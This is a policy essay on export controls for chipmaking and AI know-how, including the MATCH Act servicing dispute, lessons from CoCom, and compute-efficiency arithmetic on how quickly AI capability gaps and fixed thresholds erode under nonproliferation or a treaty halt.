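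Since October 2022, US citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, even if no American product is involved. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew staff from the memory-chip maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies. These executives could keep their jobs by changing citizenship, as Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, later did. In 2023 the Commerce Department exempted Americans employed by companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those who work for Chinese companies.

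A company needs an export licence for any controlled technology it gives to a joint venture. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has also banned Americans from some investments, including joint ventures, in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI, partly because investors bring management help and contacts as well as money. Congress put this policy into law in December 2025. These rules do little about know-how that a joint venture already has. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD licensed a processor design to joint ventures in China. The US government restricted exports to the partners in 2019, but they kept the design, and the Chinese company Hygon continued to develop processors from it.

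American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. It adds that the administration has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024, so Congress is now trying to close the servicing gap itself.

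### Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean law

Much of the know-how is outside the United States, and the governments that have it protect it in different ways:

- **The Netherlands** has required licences since September 2023 for exports of ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and related technology. It added older immersion models a year later. In 2025 the government also published a draft law to screen foreign researchers before they work on sensitive technology.
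- **Taiwan** changed its National Security Act in 2022, so that anyone who takes trade secrets in "core key technologies" for a foreign power faces five to twelve years in prison. The list of technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nm and below. Some people who work on listed technologies with government money need permission to visit China. Taiwan also investigates Chinese companies that recruit its engineers without approval. In March 2025 investigators accused SMIC of doing so through a subsidiary disguised as a Samoan company.
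- **South Korea** requires companies to get approval or notify the government before they export a "national core technology". It raised the maximum fine for leaking one to 6.5 billion won in July 2025. Under another law, from 2022, companies can agree with designated experts that they will not join a foreign competitor for a set period.

Taiwan and South Korea pay more attention to people than the Dutch do, perhaps because Chinese chipmakers have hired so many of their engineers.

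### Who may repair the machines

The dispute over servicing is the most direct test of whether a government can withhold know-how after a machine has been exported. Servicing includes repairs, software updates and training (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter rules, says that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands and that they need constant servicing. SMIC uses such machines to make its 7 nm chips.

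The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, would work in stages:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the government would list the machines and fabs it covers.
2. Allied governments would have 150 days to match American controls, including a policy of refusing licences to service machines in the listed fabs. Washington could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
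3. If an ally did not comply, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's machines. It would claim this power over any machine with American content, however little, or made using American technology.

The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's main Senate sponsor, says the listed fabs would include every facility run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. A company can now buy a machine for an older fab and later move it to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want to prevent this.

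The Senate text also counts a Chinese tool as matching the market leader's only if chipmakers outside China and other countries of concern would be at least as willing to use it in mass production as the leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. Meeting this standard is far harder than building a working prototype, and the standard is useful for judging any claim that a chokepoint no longer exists.

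In early December 2026 the bill was still not law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had also softened it so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. But on 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and would probably be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

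The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). His government says it must decide for itself what Dutch companies export. China also accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

Nobody knows how much damage a complete servicing ban would do. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year. But ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their support engineers for China locally, and some work for subcontractors. If the two companies left, Chinese fabs could hire these engineers at higher pay. The fabs would still lose the specialists who fly in from the Netherlands for unusual repairs, and presumably the advice of the engineers' former colleagues who had seen the same fault elsewhere.

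A servicing ban would probably hurt Chinese fabs more by cutting off spare parts than by cutting off know-how, since people living in China already have much of the everyday know-how. A DUV machine's laser, for example, wears out, and the replacement comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The bill is unclear on whether those suppliers could still deliver. RSLaser, a Chinese company, might replace some of the lasers, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of other parts.

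### Losing teachers and gaining customers

Export controls both hinder and help Chinese companies' learning. They remove the foreign toolmakers' engineers who used to teach fab staff. They also give Chinese toolmakers *captive customers*, fabs that would prefer a foreign machine but cannot buy one. A toolmaker needs such customers because many faults appear only when a fab uses the machine every day. SMEE, the oldest Chinese lithography company, had built a machine for 90 nm chips by 2011 but could hardly persuade anyone to use it.

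China's largest chip companies became alarmed in April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE. CSIS reports that in 2019 YMTC put more than 800 people, from its own staff and its suppliers, to work on replacing American technology, although no significant American controls applied to the company at the time. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could still legally buy most foreign parts and expert advice. For about four years, the fear of controls made chip companies keener to buy from these toolmakers while the toolmakers could still learn from foreign experts. A government that wanted to delay them would have done better to cut off both parts and advice at once, without warning.

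Chinese companies' sales of chipmaking equipment have grown rapidly from a small base. CSIS calculates that in 2023 these companies supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought. The research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 percent. Nearly all of this equipment was for making older chips.

Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The slowdown might mean that losing foreign help hurt the toolmakers, or that fabs were spending their money on foreign machines while they still could. ASML's chief executive said in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" all the equipment they had bought. CSIS accepts that its data cannot settle the question.

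Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' shares differ, but they roughly agree on how the types of tool rank. Chinese companies do best in machines that clean wafers or strip off photoresist, followed by etching and then deposition, which adds thin layers of material. They do worst in inspection and lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that analysts put China's self-sufficiency at about 50 percent in cleaning and photoresist removal. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition machines at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower and Chinese companies would struggle to make enough of them. Chinese companies have only just begun to make immersion lithography machines, in very small numbers.

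Captive customers do not seem to be the main cause of progress. Chinese companies have done worst in lithography, where controls were strictest and China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. They also became strong in etching well before the recent controls. Yin and other veterans of American toolmakers founded AMEC in 2004. In 2015 the US government lifted its controls on an important class of etching machines because AMEC was already making comparable ones in quantity.

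That is good evidence that the difficulty of the machine matters more than the controls do, as Bernstein also concludes. But it tells us little about the effect of captive customers in lithography, because Chinese fabs were not captive until recently. They could buy ASML's immersion machines, and no Chinese company had an EUV machine to sell them. The Dutch licensing rules of 2023 and 2024 began to restrict sales of immersion machines, so the first real test of that effect is happening now, as Chinese fabs install domestic ones.

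Even without US export controls, Beijing can make Chinese chipmakers buy domestic equipment. Reuters reported that the government was requiring them to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions for advanced lines where no suitable Chinese tool existed. If the United States relaxed its controls, Chinese fabs might still have to buy domestic machines, and Chinese toolmakers would regain access to foreign parts and advice.

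China had already wanted independence for years. According to CSIS, a 2015 government plan called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. The plan also set a target for Chinese companies to supply half the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, and they fell far short. Wanting independence was not enough, which suggests that customers willing to accept a worse machine could make a real difference.

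### What CoCom did to the Soviet Union

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on lists of technology to deny to the Soviet bloc through an informal group called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses CoCom's history to assess the current controls on China.

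American officials came to see know-how as the most important thing to control. The Bucy Report, written for the Defense Department in 1976, argued that technology was the "specific know-how" needed to design and manufacture a product, rather than science or the product itself. The department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. Controlling know-how made sense in principle, because a country that can make computers does not need to buy them. But civilian and military factories use the same know-how, so controls on it are hard to keep narrow. The Bucy Report even favoured restricting ordinary computers, on the grounds that using them would make Soviet society readier to exploit advanced technology.

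A lot of controlled technology got past CoCom. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were collecting foreign technology, and American and West German companies helped the Soviet Union build its most advanced chip factory. The Defense Department estimated that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The official who ran the department's export controls had earlier estimated that the controls contributed to a lead of two to five years in 1978. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that wanted strong controls.

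*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to Soviet industry's inability to absorb the technology it obtained. By the time engineers had copied a Western production line, the West was using newer technology. Factory managers had little reason to risk a new method and few links with other companies that could supply parts. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Von Hippel's research would predict this of a recipient that lacks the background to use a manual.

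China is a much better learner. Its companies sell to demanding customers at home and abroad, and many of its engineers have worked for the leaders. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives several other reasons why controls are harder to sustain today:

- CoCom's members shared a military threat, whereas the Dutch and Japanese feel less threatened by China than the Americans do and have more to lose in trade.
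- China is a central part of the world economy, so controlled goods have many more ways to reach it.
- CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each of its 42 members to decide what to export and names no target.
- American controls keep growing. In 2023 Washington extended its chip licensing rules to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Each addition gives allied companies another reason to object.

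Today's controls on EUV machines have an advantage that CoCom lacked, which weakens the comparison. CoCom tried to restrict computers, telecommunications equipment, machine tools and much else that many companies could supply. Only one company makes EUV machines, and its government has kept them out of China. CoCom's leaky embargo on milling machines is more relevant to etching machines and spare parts, which several companies sell.

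CoCom's history also shows that forcing allies to comply can fail. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to end this way, because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the bill threatens their companies' sales but not their energy supplies.

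### Whether controls hasten their own end

Supporters think the controls can protect a long lead if governments enforce them consistently. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Broadband Breakfast that the MATCH Act was "critical" to American and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking. Their best evidence is that China still has no commercial EUV machine and that Huawei makes only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Supporters can also point to solar panels and electric cars, where selling freely did not keep China dependent. CSIS notes that the United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla trained Chinese suppliers and employees who now work for its competitors.

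Critics think that controls give China the motive and the customers to replace foreign suppliers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that the controls will weaken over time as China adapts and allies lose patience. It cites Huawei, which lost access to American technology and came back with its own chips and operating system. ASML's chief executive gives a similar warning, but his company has a commercial interest in selling its machines. YMTC's early campaign to replace foreign suppliers is better evidence than either, because the company gave up suppliers it could still legally use.

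Both sides may be right about different machines. Where Chinese toolmakers were already close to their foreign rivals, as in etching and cleaning, a ban on foreign machines deprives them of little they cannot replace and gives them a protected market. In lithography they still need foreign optics, parts and experienced people, so a ban hurts them more, and a protected market helps them little until they have a machine to sell. This is a reason to control components and expertise for lithography more tightly than finished machines of other kinds. The balance will shift once a Chinese immersion machine is good enough for daily production, because each further restriction on ASML's older machines will then do more to help its Chinese competitor.

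### China's draft controls on AI technology

China has also begun to restrict exports of know-how. In October 2025 it required permission to export know-how for processing rare earths and making magnets from them, including know-how for maintaining production lines. It also barred its citizens from helping foreign projects without approval. These restrictions closely resembled the American ones on servicing and US persons. A month later, China suspended its rules for a year under a truce with the United States.

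On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers who use a model through a website, app or API. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

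The exemption for published work covers a lot, since the best Chinese developers publish their models' weights and many of their methods. The draft would therefore do little at first to stop foreigners from learning from Chinese AI. It would matter more if those developers stopped publishing, because Beijing could then decide which foreign companies received their unpublished know-how. Even then, Beijing would have the same problem Washington has with deemed exports and returning engineers, since researchers who take jobs abroad bring what they have learned with them.

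## What a delay is worth to nonproliferation

Export controls and missing know-how both slow the spread of AI capabilities. This delay is worth more to a government trying to keep its lead at the frontier, which keeps moving, than to one trying to prevent access to a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the first goal a frontier target and the second a fixed-capability target. She argues that chip controls can limit who builds the largest computing clusters but are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

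Know-how also protects a moving threshold better than a fixed one. Engineers at the frontier keep meeting problems that nobody else has faced, so they keep learning things that others don't know. Know-how for an older capability gives less protection each year because developers publish manuals, release code and change jobs.

### Why cheaper training helps both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year. Their model is

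p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Both help all developers, so the biggest spenders still reach new capabilities first, while smaller developers reach older ones.

The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

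A lead at the frontier is valuable only while extra capability remains useful. The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task can't improve much further. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth little.

### A worked example

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two rates in their RAND study. The computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and better algorithms provide roughly another threefold gain. Multiplying the rates gives a 15-fold yearly growth in *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. If the follower grows at the same rate as the leader, the gap between them is

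gap = (g × a)^L

where g is the yearly growth in training compute, a is the yearly gain from algorithms and L is the lag in years. A six-month lag is a gap of 15^0.5, or about 3.9 times. A twelve-month lag is a gap of 15 times.

For a fixed capability, the growth of the leader's budget no longer matters. The computing needed after t years is

C / a^t

where C is the amount needed at first. After four years at threefold a year, it is 81 times lower. A training run that once took 100,000 chips would take about 1,200 of the same chips for the same length of time.

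The dollar cost falls faster because chips also improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If both trends continued for four years, the cost of a $100 million training run would fall 400-fold, to about $250,000. The cost for image classifiers fell 200-fold between 2017 and 2021.

### How far to trust the numbers

The threefold rate is rounded from a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Four years contain six such halvings, which gives a 64-fold fall instead of the 81-fold fall from the rounded rate.

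Rounding is a small problem compared with the uncertainty about the rate itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, though it relies on a 2024 study and may not be an independent check. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by weighting different capability levels subjectively. The median across those levels is 16. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.)

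With training compute still growing fivefold, these rates imply:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gap from a 6-month lag | Gap from a 12-month lag | Fall in compute for a fixed capability over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 16 times |
| 3 times (RAND) | 3.9 times | 15 times | 81 times |
| 6 times | 5.5 times | 30 times | About 1,300 times |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 7.1 times | 50 times | 10,000 times |
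| 16 times (MIRI's median) | 8.9 times | 80 times | About 66,000 times |

When algorithms improve faster, a lag of the same length leaves a follower further behind the frontier, but a fixed threshold also stops being effective sooner. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a permanent ban on a fixed capability eventually fails.

The higher rates probably apply only to the last column. Distillation reproduces an existing capability with far less compute, but doesn't by itself produce a better model than the original. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an earlier model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Fixed capability thresholds may therefore come within reach faster than the frontier advances. A tenfold yearly rate also looks suspiciously high over long periods, since it implies a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have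 fairly similar designs.

Small developers also may not get the full gain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so an improvement that works better at large scale could look like steady progress over time. If most gains are of this kind, a group with a few hundred chips will catch up more slowly than the formula predicts. But Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and it's less clear that those gains require ever larger training runs.

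The fivefold annual growth in training compute may not last either. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only until they hold most of that supply. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a six-month lag would mean a 2.7-fold gap instead of a 3.9-fold one.

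Nobody can convert these gaps directly into differences in what models can do. The calculation shows the direction of time's effect but is much less reliable about its size.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, aims to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other malicious users indefinitely. The level of capability it restricts is fixed. Toner describes the three parts of nonproliferation as tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. The strategy deals with rival great powers separately, mainly through the threat that they will sabotage one another's AI projects.

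Toner accepts the danger but thinks an indefinite ban would be ineffective and oppressive. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one took less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She says something that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

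That fall is faster than the training figures alone would predict. With the chips needed falling threefold a year, a training run that first took 100,000 chips would still need about 11,000 after two years, and more than ten years would pass before one chip was enough. A capability reaches laptops sooner because a developer with many chips trains a small model and publishes it. Securing weights therefore does more to keep a fixed level of capability from spreading than other developers' lack of know-how does, but only if every developer that can reach that level keeps its weights private. Several Chinese developers publish theirs.

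### Whether nuclear controls are the wrong model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to the nuclear comparison itself. It gives three reasons:

- AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, most of them civilian.
- No AI input is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have moved them and competitors can eventually learn to make them.
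- Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The article calls the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. It argues that export controls on AI give governments a limited time, and they then have to decide how to use it.

The point about inputs is right for published algorithms and weights but too pessimistic about lithography. A machine that China may need another decade or more to reproduce is much easier to withhold than a file, though not as easy to withhold as plutonium. The point about gradual value is also a reason to want a delay. If each improvement in AI is useful, a government gains something by staying a year ahead, even though its rival keeps improving. Staying ahead helps much less if the government fears one particular use, because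 an attacker only needs a model good enough for that use.

### Halting frontier training by treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, proposes to stop the AI frontier from advancing. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

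The proposal estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the delay might last a couple of years.

Halting the largest runs turns a moving threshold into a fixed one, so the treaty has the same weakness as other bans on a fixed capability. If training efficiency triples each year, then after four years a permitted run of just under 10²⁴ operations could do what had needed about 81 × 10²⁴ when the treaty began. That is more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 66 × 10²⁴ for GPT-5. After eight years, a job that had needed 100,000 H100s would need about 15, which is below the monitoring limit.

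The treaty would therefore restrict research on more capable AI and on ways around its monitoring. Its designers say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no alternative. They are especially worried about sudden advances, since the transformer alone reduced the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many gains depend on scale, the ban on large runs would itself slow algorithmic progress. That would leave less progress for the research restrictions to prevent, but governments could not safely assume this in advance.

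### What would fade and what would remain

Some of the know-how behind frontier AI would fade during a halt. Engineers who keep huge training runs going would take other jobs, teams would lose the habit of working together, and suppliers would stop making parts that only the largest clusters need. A halt might therefore seem to offer a chance to uninvent frontier AI, as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for nuclear weapons.

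But people would still practise many of the same skills. The treaty allows smaller training runs and lets companies operate large clusters for existing models, so engineers would keep diagnosing faulty chips and improving software. Manuals for model training already exist, and the remaining AI models could help teach newcomers. Experience running the largest training jobs is the most likely to disappear.

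Papers, code, weights and chips would remain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classifies algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also save many copies during training, so a government could delete a model and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copy survived. A developer that broke the treaty could start from a finished model, an advantage that no country starting a nuclear weapons programme from scratch has had.

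Chipmaking know-how would be easier to lose, because people maintain it by operating fabs and building machines every day. The treaty's designers say that if governments shut down existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what frontier AI requires. They chose not to propose this because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI. So the form of halt that would rely most on lost know-how would also require the greatest sacrifice.

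The know-how that keeps chipmaking concentrated also helps the milder treaty, because inspectors can track new chips more easily when they come from a few factories. Barnett recommends export controls partly to preserve this advantage. A self-sufficient China would give inspectors more factories to visit, but China would be a founding member of the treaty, so a new chip industry in a country outside it would be a greater problem.

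Losing know-how could also harm the treaty. Inspections would need people who could recognise a disguised training run, and those people would become scarce if nobody trained large models. Governments that hoped to resume development safely would want to keep some experienced teams together.

### Earlier attempts to restrict research

Scientists have voluntarily paused research when the risk was clear and the pause was short. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules, and the work resumed. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, but the pause lasted about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some similar experiments.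 All of these pauses were too short for researchers in the field to lose their expertise.

Longer restrictions have depended heavily on verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

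American nuclear secrecy lasted much longer. A 1946 law made information about weapons design secret as soon as anyone produced it, even outside government. Few businesses needed that information, and a bomb also required hard-to-produce material. Even so, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Encryption was the opposite case, because businesses needed it and anyone could copy it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and that protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code was speech. An American law against publishing AI training methods would probably face the same objection.

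Commercial demand and easy copying defeated encryption controls, and AI research has both. But frontier training needs large facilities, and by the treaty proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it would restrict. Inspectors could interview many of them. These conditions make a verified restriction more plausible than the encryption case suggests, at least until AI systems can do the research themselves.

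### What the restrictions would cost

The treaty's designers admit that it would sacrifice beneficial AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Tracking chips and researchers could also help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction and that even a 10 percent chance is intolerable. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

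Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation would delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most and would require ever more intrusive rules. A government might begin with chips, then restrict open-weight models, and eventually control what researchers publish or where they work. They also call the approach brittle because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. But their estimate of a few months applies to the present, when developers freely publish models. A treaty that stopped publication might achieve a longer delay, though it would involve the kind of intrusive rules they warn about.

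Besides posing a risk to innovation, licensing the release of models misses dangers from models that a company uses only internally, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

Barnett argues that governments can keep the option of halting later at relatively small cost by tracking chips, requiring developers to report capabilities and working on ways to monitor data centres. Some of these measures would cost more than he suggests. Barnett would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would have to rent computing from large providers. He argues that governments should act early because nobody knows in advance which model or how many untracked chips would make a halt impossible.

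### Using the time

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping operators of power grids and other vital services improve their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for disease outbreaks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to work on adaptation as well as on restricting AI capabilities.

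Defenders can also use frontier models. If a better model could always defeat an attack by a weaker one, staying ahead at the frontier would be enough to protect against a fixed capability, even after attackers acquired it. Toner thinks this works only to some extent. Pilz and colleagues expect it to help in computer security, where a stronger model can find software flaws before attackers do, but warn that biotechnology may strongly favour the attacker.

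The value of a buffer depends on how quickly people can act. Six months may be enough to fix known flaws in widely used software, but probably not to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals or build new vaccine factories. People have to start preparing for those projects before the dangerous capability exists. Toner therefore wants better forecasts as well as some delay in releasing models. A reliable warning a year before the frontier reached a capability, followed by a six-month lag before it spread, would give defenders 18 months.
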